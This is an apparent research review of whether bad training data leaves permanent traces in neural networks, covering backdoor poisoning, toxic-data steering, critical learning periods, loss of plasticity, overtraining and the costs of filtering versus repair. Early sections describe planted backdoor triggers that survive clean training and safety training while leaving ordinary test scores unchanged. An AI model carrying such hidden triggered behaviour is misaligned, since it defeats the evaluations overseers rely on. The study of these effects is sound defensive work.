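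These clean stretches were short. Where Souly and colleagues give a minimum, it is 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. Kocyigit and Yildirim's leaked questions were followed by more than six times as much clean text, so we can't conclude that backdoors fade more slowly than leaked tests. At first, phrases that merely resembled the trigger also sometimes caused the switch to German. Clean text soon almost eliminated this side effect of the poisoning, while the response to the trigger itself declined slowly.

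Training aimed at the behaviour was far more effective. When Souly and colleagues briefly trained Pythia on German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost stopped working. GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned a similar backdoor in fine-tuning, and a hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But the developers of a real model wouldn't know which behaviour to train against, and Souly and colleagues say they haven't tested realistic post-training. They also note that a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors that survived standard safety training, especially in larger models, although those backdoors were also introduced in fine-tuning.

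### Clean text at the same time as the poison

Clean text mixed in with the poison has a less predictable effect. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of four sizes with the same number of poisoned documents. The poison had about the same effect on all of them, even though the largest model had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This seems quite different from the leaked tests, whose effect weakened as models read more text. But larger models learn more from each example, which may have offset the dilution. Comparing models of the same size avoids this problem, but the amount of text they read varied only fourfold.

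Adding clean examples during fine-tuning can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), earlier studies had found that clean examples left that effect unchanged, weakened it, or tied it more closely to the trigger. In the paper's own experiments, poisoned examples that did little or nothing by themselves taught the model a triggered trait once clean examples were added. These results don't show what later training on clean data does, but they are a reason not to judge a dataset only by its proportion of bad text.

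A backdoor also leaves ordinary test scores unchanged. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed poisoned models through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. Without the trigger, the post-trained models showed the planted behaviour in at most 0.06% of their answers and did ordinary tasks as well as models trained on clean data. A developer who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't tell from these scores whether the backdoor has faded.

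### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

Toxic text seems an obvious thing to leave out of pretraining, because models imitate what they read. But a model also needs to recognise toxicity to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suspected that a model which reads very little toxic text represents it poorly, mixing it up with unrelated concepts. They measure this as entanglement. If *v_i* is the direction of a concept in the activations, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with the direction of any other concept:

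*E_i* = max |*v_i* · *v_j*| over all *j* ≠ *i*

Suppose the direction for toxicity lies at 60 degrees to the direction for medicine. Their overlap is cos 60° = 0.5, so moving the activations one unit against the toxicity direction also moves them half a unit against the medicine direction. If the two directions were perpendicular, the same change would not move the activations along the medicine direction.

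Some entanglement is unavoidable when a network has more concepts than dimensions. The team first trained tiny networks to represent 12 features in four dimensions. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement can't be lower than √((*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)), which here is √(8/44), or 0.43. In practice, the average was about 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, but became less so as the team added examples of them.

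Li and colleagues then pretrained Olmo 1B, a language model, on cleaned web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The toxic share ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five points. They trained linear probes on each attention head's activations to detect whether a text was toxic. On average, the probes were about one point more accurate in the 25% model than in the model with no 4chan posts (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The gain was small, but the 25% model also had more heads where the probes did particularly well, and those heads are the best suited to steering.

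The next table compares the clean model with the model whose training text was 10% toxic. The first two numbers in each cell are toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The third is the model's error in predicting ordinary web text, a measure of how much the treatment harmed the model.

| Treatment | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
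| None | 41.4 / 31.2 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 / 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 31.0 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 / 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 / 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic with any of the treatments. Steering at the same strength also raised its error on ordinary text more, so the fairest comparison is between settings with about the same error. Medium steering of the toxic-trained model and strong steering of the clean one have similar errors (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the toxic-trained model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts. Its advantage is clearer with weak steering, where it matches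 the medium-steered clean model on Real Toxicity Prompts, beats it on ToxiGen, and has lower error.

The model with 10% toxic text was also less toxic than the clean one after DPO, with a ToxiGen score of 27.5 compared with 38.9. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was less than two points. Above 10% toxic text, steering began to work less well, but the results were still better than for the clean model. Li and colleagues also attacked the two strongly steered models with 200 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the toxic-trained model and 46% on the clean one, but with that number of prompts, a difference this large could easily be chance.

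Part of the benefit may have come simply from more training text. The team kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models trained on 4chan were trained on more text in total. Training another model on the same amount of extra text from a less toxic forum would show how much of the improvement came from toxicity.

Still, the experiment is a good reason not to equate lasting internal change with damage. Toxic text made the untreated model behave worse, but it apparently also gave the model a clearer representation of toxicity, which later training could use. Whether the same holds for text with hazardous instructions is a separate question. It is less certain how long this representation lasts. The DPO result suggests that it survives at least one kind of post-training, but the probes measured the models before that training.

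### Vocabulary directions in the output layer

A language model's last layer gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It does this with a table of weights *W* that has one row per token, and the score is the product of that row with the final activations. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, splits this table into directions, ordered by strength, with a standard method called singular value decomposition:

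*W* = *USVᵀ*

The columns of *V* are directions in the activations, *S* holds their strengths, and the columns of *U* show how much each direction raises the score of each token. So for any direction, we can list the tokens the model is most likely to output when its activations point that way. The method requires only the weights and the model's vocabulary.

Miyashita compared the 30 strongest directions in two small models before and after post-training. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, several directions present in both versions favoured words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print. Miyashita concluded that these directions came from the pretraining data and that post-training didn't remove them.

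The evidence that bad data left lasting damage here is weak. Readers can't check the words, Miyashita had no access to the training data, and the paper doesn't test whether the post-trained model is more likely to use the words. They appeared in loose lists that mixed unrelated subjects, so the directions may not represent anything offensive in particular. Even if they do, that isn't necessarily damage, because a model needs to represent an insult to recognise one.

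Post-training also hardly changed the output layer of the other model, Gemma 2 2B. The most coherent direction in that layer favoured English words spelled with the long *s*, which printers used before the nineteenth century. This direction survived just as well, but it would hardly count as damage, so survival alone is little evidence of damage. The comparison does support the more modest claim that post-training can change how a model behaves without changing the main directions of its output layer.

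### What might make a trace last

Repetition is the best-supported factor in whether a trace persists. More copies leave a stronger trace, especially if they recur throughout training. The rarity of the trigger and whether later data counteract the trace probably matter too. None of these experiments varied all three factors together, so how they combine is conjecture.

Some direct evidence suggests that rarity helps a trace last. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted meaningless strings in the training text and found that the model memorised strings of rare tokens more easily than strings of random ones. A possible reason comes from Palit and colleagues' small network, where training on a new fact moves an old one in proportion to the overlap between their questions. If the overlap falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the same training moves the old fact only a fiftieth as far. A rare trigger probably has little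 in common with ordinary text, so training on ordinary text would do little to change the response to it. If phrases that only resembled the trigger had more in common with ordinary text, this would also explain why Pythia soon stopped reacting to them. But rarity can't be necessary for a trace to last, because the biased comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' experiment survived without any trigger.

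Differences in how directly later data opposed the bad behaviour explain the clearest contrasts in behaviour. Safety training removed the one planted effect that it directly opposed, and English answers to German questions nearly stopped the switch to German. Such examples produce a large error exactly where the bad behaviour occurs, so training corrects that behaviour quickly. The trace can survive this correction, as the incoherent answers to the trigger show. Effects can also fade without opposition. The inflated scores from leaked test questions disappeared after training on ordinary web text, which doesn't contradict the leaked answers. Later data can also reinforce a trace, which is probably how the practice questions brought the leaked material back.

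A harmless experiment with invented facts could separate these factors. Researchers could train a model on few or many copies of each fact, using common or rare names, and then continue training on text that either contradicts the facts or never mentions them. Once the model stopped giving the original answers, they could teach it the facts again and compare how quickly it learned them with how quickly a control model that had never seen them did. This would help show whether contradiction had erased the facts or only suppressed them.

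The tweet-trained Llama's longest repair run on web text used 2.4 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 23 billion tokens of clean text that followed the leak in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment. The learning rates and the kinds of harm also differ, so we can't tell whether 23 billion tokens would have restored the Llama's reasoning. Repair with worked solutions would probably take far less text, because they directly counter the habit of answering without reasoning.

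## Bad data early in training: critical periods and lost capacity to learn

Most of the networks discussed so far had a useful ability before harmful training removed or hid it. A network trained on bad data first has no such ability to lose yet, but it may later learn the ability poorly, however much good data it gets. Permanent damage can therefore mean either that a network has lost an ability but can relearn it as well as a new network could, or that its capacity to learn has suffered, so that it learns the ability more slowly than a new network would, or never as well.

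To detect the second kind of damage, we have to compare the network with one trained from random weights on the same good data. Luo and colleagues' network may have had both kinds, since it ended up relearning most levels of the deleted rules more slowly than a new network had learned them.

### Training on blurred pictures first

A kitten that has one eye covered in its first months can permanently lose sight in that eye, while covering an adult cat's eye does little harm. Biologists call the sensitive stage a critical period. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. At the start of training, they blurred every picture by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained on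 sharp pictures for 160 epochs (passes over the data), as many as the control network had in total.

If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate than the control, with up to three times as many errors. When the blur lasted only 40 epochs, it did the most harm if it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none if it began late in training.

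Networks that first trained on upside-down pictures, or with the class labels swapped, soon caught up with the control. Replacing the pictures with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blurring them. The researchers attribute this to noise containing nothing to learn about real pictures, whereas blurred pictures teach the network that pictures have no fine detail.

The effect of blur also appeared in other network designs, with another training method, and in a network that classified handwritten digits. The effect was stronger in deeper networks.

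### What the Fisher information shows

To see what had changed inside the networks, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly the output depends on each weight. For one weight *w*, the Fisher information is

*F* = average of (∂ log *p*(*y* | *x*) / ∂*w*)²

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the network gives to class *y* for picture *x*. The average is over pictures from the dataset and classes drawn from the network's own predictions. If increasing one weight by 0.01 changes the log probability by 0.03, the slope is 3 and the picture contributes 3² = 9 to the average. If the same increase in another weight changes the log probability by only 0.001, the slope is 0.1 and the picture contributes 0.1² = 0.01. The network's output would barely change if we changed or deleted the second weight. The sum of *F* over a layer's weights measures how much the output depends on that layer.

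In normal training, the total rose quickly at first and then fell, even though accuracy kept improving. The network was most sensitive to blur at about the time of the rise. The normally trained network relied mainly on its middle layers, but one trained on blurred pictures for 100 epochs relied more on its top layers, and this balance hardly changed after the pictures became sharp. The balance partly recovered when the blur ended earlier, and training on upside-down pictures didn't disturb it.

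Fisher information describes the influence of weights, not the content of activations, so these measurements can't show whether the middle layers represented fine detail. The first layer's filters, which are small patterns of weights that respond to matching patches of a picture, give more direct evidence. The healthy network had many filters for fine detail, but the network that saw sharp pictures only after its critical period still had just smooth filters, which respond to broad shapes and gradual changes in colour. This second network seems never to have learned the representation it needed, rather than to have learned it and then lost it.

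### A higher learning rate for the repair

The main experiment reduced the learning rate by 3% after every epoch. After 100 epochs of training on blurred pictures, the rate had fallen to about 5% of its initial value (0.97¹⁰⁰). The damaged network then trained on as many sharp pictures as the control, but learned from them in much smaller steps.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the loss of accuracy, then reset the learning rate to its initial value when the blur ended. This recovered almost all the lost accuracy, and restarting at higher rates generally worked better. The damage was therefore permanent only under the training schedule used by Achille and colleagues, who had thought no amount of further training could overcome it. They had also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, but that rate was 0.001, a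 fiftieth of the initial rate in their main experiment.

Pawlak's paper doesn't report what happened to the filters, so we don't know whether the repaired network learned to detect fine detail or learned to classify the pictures another way.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage to part of what a network has learned. When Pawlak degraded the pictures of only some classes at the start of training, the network later confused those classes with the undamaged ones, and resetting the learning rate helped less. In a similar study of language models, we would want separate scores for the subjects the bad data covered.

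### Critical periods in linear networks

A falling learning rate can't be the only cause of critical periods, because Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found them in networks trained at a constant learning rate. The layers of these networks only multiply and add. Several such layers together can compute only what a single layer could, but having several changes how the network learns.

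In the first experiment, the network had two parallel pathways, like two eyes. When the researchers blocked one early in training, the other learned all the features, and the blocked pathway didn't catch up after they reopened it. Blocking a pathway late in training had almost no effect. The lasting change in the network's internal organisation did no harm, because the network as a whole still learned to give the right outputs.

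The second experiment did find harm. The network had to fill in the missing numbers in a table of 100 rows and 100 columns, much as a film service predicts ratings its customers haven't given. The table was a sum of five simple patterns, and the network was trained on 2,000 of the table's 10,000 entries. Networks that had first trained for a long time on a table made of ten patterns filled in the missing numbers less accurately than fresh networks did. Training first on a table made of two patterns did no harm.

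The equation for the strength σ of one pattern in a network with *D* layers suggests why:

dσ/d*t* = −*D* · σ^(2 − 2/*D*) · *g*

where *g* measures how much the error would rise if the pattern became stronger. With three layers, the exponent is 4/3, so a pattern ten times as strong as another changes more than 20 times as fast for the same *g*. Patterns left over from the first table are already strong, so they can adapt to the visible entries before the right patterns have had time to grow. Once the visible entries fit, training has no reason to remove the leftovers, though they give wrong values for the hidden entries.

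With 4,000 visible entries, the effect disappeared because the old patterns could no longer fit them all. Kleinman and colleagues conclude that critical periods depend mainly on the network's depth and the data's structure. Their result doesn't contradict Pawlak's, since a higher learning rate can still counteract a cause that exists at any learning rate. It also suggests that training on more varied data, which the old solution can't fit, might be another way to repair the damage.

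### Warm starts

Early training can do harm even when nothing is wrong with the data. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), Ash and Adams trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it. Continuing from old weights in this way is called a warm start. They compared the results with fresh networks that trained on the whole dataset from the beginning. The table shows accuracy on new pictures for an 18-layer network:

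| Dataset and training method | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN), Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |

Both kinds of network fitted their training pictures equally well, but the warm-started ones did worse on new pictures. A few epochs of training on half the data were enough to cause some of this gap. Warm-starting hardly affected logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers.

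Ash and Adams found learning rates and batch sizes that closed the warm-start gap, but the warm-started networks then took about as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. Pawlak closed the gap completely by resetting the learning rate. Ash and Adams' result suggests that this may work because a high rate makes the network forget its early training, which is close to starting again. That matters little for a small image classifier, but repairing a language model this way would erase most of what makes it useful.

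Ash and Adams' own remedy, shrink and perturb, keeps more of the earlier learning. Before each new round of training, it changes every weight θ to

θ_new = λθ_old + *p*

where λ is between 0 and 1 and *p* is a small random number. In a simple network of *L* layers, shrinking the weights multiplies all the output scores by λ*ᴸ*. With three layers and λ = 0.6, scores of 10 for "cat" and 5 for "dog" become 2.16 and 1.08. "Cat" still wins, but its probability falls from 99% to 75% if these are the only classes. The network keeps its answers but becomes less certain of them.

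A warm-started network has almost no error left on the old pictures, so the new ones dominate its learning. Making the network less certain lets both halves of the data influence the weights again. When Ash and Adams added pictures a thousand at a time, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as starting afresh each time and took much less training.

When Ash and Adams trained networks on one dataset and then on a small part of another, a warm start (starting from the old weights) often helped. It tended to hurt when the second dataset was large enough to train a good network by itself.

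### Networks that stop learning

A network that learns many tasks in turn can gradually lose its ability to learn new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated this by training networks on a sequence of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. The tasks didn't get harder, and the team tested networks on each task right after training on it, so forgetting couldn't lower the scores. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network or worse.

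In another experiment, a network learned 100 classes of pictures, five at a time, while continuing to train on all the earlier ones. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The team found three changes inside networks that were losing plasticity:

- Many units (the individual neurons) were almost never active, so they contributed little to the output and received little correction.
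- The activations had a lower stable rank, which means roughly that they varied in fewer independent directions and the units largely duplicated one another.
- In a network that controlled a simulated walking robot, the weights kept growing, which makes each further correction small in proportion.

Unlike ordinary drift, these changes could explain why a network would learn badly, and treatments that counter them also helped. A penalty on large weights and a version of shrink and perturb both helped, but continual backpropagation, which regularly gives a small share of the least-used units new random weights, worked best. It completely prevented the loss of plasticity in the experiment with 100 classes. These treatments ran throughout training, so their success shows that networks can avoid losing plasticity but doesn't show that they can recover it once lost.

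The pictures in these experiments were good data, so an impaired capacity to learn isn't by itself evidence of bad data. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes this general loss of capacity from the critical periods in two-pathway linear networks, where one half of the network takes over after experimenters impair the other half.

### Overtrained language models

Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. The closest evidence for such models comes from very long pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same instruction tuning to copies of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. The copies with more pretraining were better before tuning, but afterward the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did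 about 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on the ARC science questions. The team calls this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't see it in a version with 7 billion weights, which they also tested up to 3 trillion tokens.

Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. They trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. In a simplified linear network that learns its features one at a time, strongest first, learning a feature of strength σ changes the error after noise by about

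(2*d*γ² − σ)σ

where *d* is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. Suppose 2*d*γ² is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 lowers the error by 3, but one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Noise can damage every feature the network has learned, and the weak features it learns late aren't worth that risk.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility to the falling learning rate in pretraining. A lower rate lets a model settle where its error rises more steeply when the weights change, so later training disturbs its abilities more. The final rate alone can't explain the fragility, because Springer and colleagues reduced it to zero in all their small models and still found that the longer-trained ones were more fragile. But the longer-trained models had also spent more steps at low rates, so the effects of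 longer training and low learning rates are hard to separate.

Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each at different learning rates, and compared them at points where they had learned the new material equally well. Higher rates had harmed general abilities more and rotated the main directions of the activations further. A rotation can be harmless, so the angles alone don't explain the loss. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate is still useful advice, since it preserves more of the old abilities. This is the reverse of Pawlak's advice for image networks, because a language model has far more worth preserving.

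Overtraining might help explain why even clean web text harmed the Llama model in the tweet study. According to Springer and colleagues, Llama 3 8B was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per weight. OLMo-1B began to show overtraining at about 2,500 tokens per weight, while the 7-billion-weight model showed none at about 430. Llama's ratio falls between these, so some fragility is plausible, though we don't know whether this ratio is what matters.

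### Does early text hold a language model back?

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested for critical periods more directly. They trained small image networks first on pictures with random labels, then on pictures with mostly correct labels. Narrow networks still performed worse than those that had started with correct labels, even though they could no longer reproduce most of the random ones. The early training did little harm to wide networks, perhaps because they reused fewer of the units that had responded most strongly in the first phase.

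The researchers then pretrained language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. For the first half of training, some models were trained on English and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. For the second half, all of them were trained on a mixture that was three-quarters English. At every size, the models that had started with other material were worse at predicting English by the end.

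This is weak evidence for a critical period. English made up 87.5% of the training text for the models that started with it, but only 37.5% for the others, so we would expect the others to be worse at English even if early training had done no harm. The largest models were also trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes, little more than one byte per weight, so they had probably not learned all they could. A better control would be a fresh model trained only on the second half of the training text. If it predicted English better than the models first trained on something else, that would show the early text had made them worse at English.

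Their remedy, Exposure Therapy, replaces 30% of the training steps with English text from the start. It improved performance on English and the average over both kinds of text. But it also raised the share of English from 37.5% to about 56%, so a better balance between the two may explain part of the gain.

Two other studies suggest that early or poor text need not cause lasting harm. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026), Guo, Peng and colleagues first trained a billion-weight model on 65 million tokens of artificial sequences with learnable structure. The model then needed up to 49% less natural text, some of it deliberately corrupted, to match the error of a model trained without those sequences. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models trained for long enough tolerate low-quality text and can even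 benefit from it, but that such text does harm when less computing power is available for training. That study concerns the choice of pretraining text rather than its order, so it doesn't rule out critical periods.

### Synthetic pictures and CLIP

An experiment in *stable-pretraining-v1* (Balestriero, Van Assel and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a drop in accuracy can look like damage to representations. The researchers took CLIP, an already trained model that relates pictures to text, and trained it further on computer-generated pictures. Its accuracy on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes fell from 77.7% to 59.0% after one epoch and to 50.4% after eight. They conclude that synthetic data can quickly harm "representation quality".

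Their accuracy measure can't show this. CLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers and each class name into another, then picks the class whose list is closest to the picture's. Accuracy can therefore fall because the representations of the pictures got worse, because those of the class names did, or because the two are no longer aligned. The right class was still among the five closest for 81.3% of the photographs, so clearly much of the information survived.

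Training new linear probes on the image representations would help distinguish these explanations. The same paper uses such probes on other models but reports none for this experiment. It also reports no control trained on real photographs and no attempt to repair the model. The result therefore shows that CLIP's performance was damaged quickly, but not whether the damage is permanent or specific to synthetic images.

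### From small image networks to large language models

The tweet-trained Llama differs from the blurred-picture networks mainly in timing. It had finished pretraining before it was trained on the tweets, and Achille and colleagues found that late blur did little lasting harm. If language models have similar critical periods, Llama's was probably over by then. A critical period is therefore a poor explanation for its failure to recover, though it could matter for junk text at the start of pretraining.

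The kind of damage also differs. Blur removes fine detail from every picture, so the network can't learn to detect it. Viral tweets still contain ordinary words and grammar, which Llama had already learned from other text. Language models' large size probably also protects them, if Harwani and Zheng's results with wide image networks apply to them.

We could test whether the tweets harmed Llama's capacity to learn by teaching the junk-trained model and its control a newly invented language, using plenty of text and several learning rates. If the junk-trained model learned the language as well as the control but still did worse at science questions, the tweets would have damaged particular abilities rather than its general capacity to learn.

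In the small linear networks, old patterns survived because there was too little new data to rule them out. Llama's repair data may also have been too limited to rule out a habit of answering without reasoning.

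## What permanence means for choosing training data

A developer with a new collection of text can remove the doubtful parts before training, or train on everything and repair the model if it gets worse. The second plan avoids the work of filtering text that may turn out to be harmless if repair takes little effort and is nearly complete, but the developer has to filter first if repair recovers little.

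### The cost of filtering and the cost of repair

Let *F* be the cost of filtering, including the value of the good text that the filter throws away. Let *p* be the chance that the unfiltered text damages the model, *C* the cost of a repair, *H* the cost of the damage if nobody repaired it, and *R* the recovery fraction. The expected cost of training first is then

*p* × (*C* + (1 − *R*) × *H*)

A filter also misses some bad text. If a share *m* of that expected cost remains after filtering, then filtering first costs

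*F* + *m* × *p* × (*C* + (1 − *R*) × *H*)

Suppose that filtering costs $1 million, the text has a 30% chance of doing damage, a repair costs $0.5 million, the unrepaired damage would cost $10 million, and a fifth of the expected cost gets past the filter:

| Plan | Repair recovers 90% | Repair recovers 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Train first, repair if necessary | $0.45 million | $2.55 million |
| Filter first | $1.09 million | $1.51 million |

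With these invented numbers, filtering first is cheaper whenever repair recovers less than about 63% of the loss.

The choice between filtering data before training and repairing the model afterward can depend on which ability a product needs. Repair recovered roughly two thirds of the long-text performance that the tweet-trained Llama had lost, but less than a third of the lost reasoning performance. A firm that uses the model to search contracts might therefore train on unfiltered data and repair later, while one that sells a science tutor should filter first. If a product needs several abilities, the developer should calculate the loss remaining after repair, (1 − *R*) × *H*, for each and add up the results, because an average recovery fraction can hide a loss that matters to the product.

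It is hard to predict how much harm will remain after filtering, because harm isn't proportional to the amount of bad text. When viral tweets made up a fifth of Llama's training text instead of all of it, nearly all of their extra harm disappeared. But Souly and colleagues found that a roughly fixed number of planted documents was enough to poison a model, however much clean text surrounded them. A filter that catches 80% of the bad documents might therefore prevent almost all the damage from viral tweets but very little of the damage from planted documents.

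### Going back to a saved checkpoint

Permanent damage is a weaker argument for filtering if the developer has a checkpoint from before the bad data. Going back to that checkpoint restores the old abilities, even if the bad data erased them from the damaged copy, but the developer then has to repeat any good training that came afterwards.

Suppose this costs $2 million in the example. If the developer always finds the damage in time, training first has an expected cost of $0.6 million (30% of $2 million), whatever fraction repair recovers. Even if repair recovers only 20%, training first is cheaper as long as the developer finds the damage in time at least two-thirds of the time.

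In the tweet experiment, the damaged copy is easy to replace because Meta's original Llama 3 8B still exists. The failed repairs would matter to someone who had since trained the damaged copy on something valuable, or who had noticed the damage too late.

To repeat a stretch of pretraining, a developer needs the old weights. Nadkarni and colleagues also list the text in its original order, the full training settings, and the state of the optimiser, which includes the running averages that a method such as Adam uses to size its steps. The developer also has to find the suspect documents, which is difficult. In Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments on factual knowledge and gender bias, the documents they identified didn't fully explain the models' behaviour. Dropping the whole batch avoids this search but loses the good text in the batch.

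A saved checkpoint doesn't help when bad text is spread throughout pretraining, because every useful checkpoint has already been trained on it. Saved checkpoints also don't help people who have only the released weights, if the damage happened before the release. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's point that a developer can't recall a faulty model after the public has downloaded it. But someone who damages a downloaded model with their own fine-tuning can download the original again.

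The other condition is that someone notices the damage. Llama's decline showed after a single pass over the tweets, so a test at that point would have caught it. Backdoors and conditional misalignment can leave scores on ordinary tests unchanged, and the developer may learn of them only after release. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue for watching models during training and changing the data when something starts to go wrong. They cite evidence that a model's intermediate checkpoints are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what it will have memorised by the end of training.

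### Filtering hazardous knowledge or removing it later

The best comparison of early and late action comes from work on knowledge that developers don't want a model to have. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, and for some of the models they first filtered out text related to biological threats. The strict filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

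The filtered models did poorly on questions about the hazardous material, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. Other models learned from the unfiltered text and then had post-training designed to scramble their activations on the subject, which at first suppressed the knowledge about as well. When the researchers then trained both groups on the subject, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the models treated after pretraining.

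Removing knowledge after training mostly suppresses it, whereas a model trained on filtered text never learns much of it. This suggests that knowledge is hard to erase even on purpose, which is a problem for removing hazardous knowledge but encouraging for repairing accidental damage. The comparison is limited because O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on the missing subject itself, which should bring suppressed knowledge back much faster than the general-purpose text used for repairs in the tweet study.

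Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, ran a similar comparison with medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed either whole medical documents or only the medical words and phrases within documents, then counted how many tokens of medical text their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. The model trained without medical words and phrases needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with a leading removal method after pretraining. The model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many, so how a developer filters can matter as much as whether they filter early.

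One likely reason document filtering is weak is that some otherwise non-medical documents contain medical passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from short French passages in English documents. In their own experiment, training on unfiltered text needed only about a thirtieth of the computing power to match the medical performance of the largest document-filtered model, and less than a seven-thousandth to match that of the model trained without medical words.

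O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. This would fit with the model that became easier to steer away from toxicity after being trained on 4chan posts.

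### When to introduce safety data

Developers can also rewrite harmful text instead of removing it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when a model should first meet such material. They used three kinds:

- harmful passages that another model had rewritten to explain the danger
- conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request
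- in some runs, harmful text with a special warning tag inserted at random points.

The models each had 1.7 billion weights and were trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety material entered the mixture at the start, after 20% of the training or after 60%, depending on the model, and each model trained only on safe text until then. Another model trained only on safe text throughout. All the models later had the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals.

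With ordinary text generation, the models whose training introduced the safety material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were generally the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. Before instruction tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which can weaken safety training even though the material is harmless. Introducing the safety material at 20% gave the best protection against this.

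The result was different with a generation method that discards possible continuations when the model expects a warning tag to come next. With this method, the models that had seen the tags from the beginning were the safest, including after the mathematics training. However, the models with 20% and 60% starts did best against prompts optimised to break their safety training. With ordinary generation, timing made no clear difference against these attacks.

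Linear probes on the last layer separated safe from harmful text best in the models trained on the material from the start. The difference was slight without the tags and larger with them. However, these models weren't the safest with ordinary generation. A clearer representation of harm seems to have helped mainly when the generation method used it.

Starting earlier also means training on more safety material, so the study doesn't isolate timing. Sam and colleagues reply that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of material. That is a fair answer for ordinary generation, but not for the probes, which did best on the models trained on the most safety material. In all four schedules, any harmful text had been rewritten or tagged, so the study doesn't show whether acting early works better than the common practice of training on everything and correcting the model later. It does show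 that identical safety training at the end didn't remove the differences made by pretraining.

### Screening by popularity and quality

Xing and colleagues suggest screening social media posts by engagement, which platforms already record. This would remove little text, because only about 3% of the tweets in their collection had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. But it might not achieve much, because randomly drawn tweets, few of which can have been viral, also did much of the harm to Llama's handling of long texts. The screen would be most useful for a collection that favours popular posts, such as one gathered from a recommendation feed.

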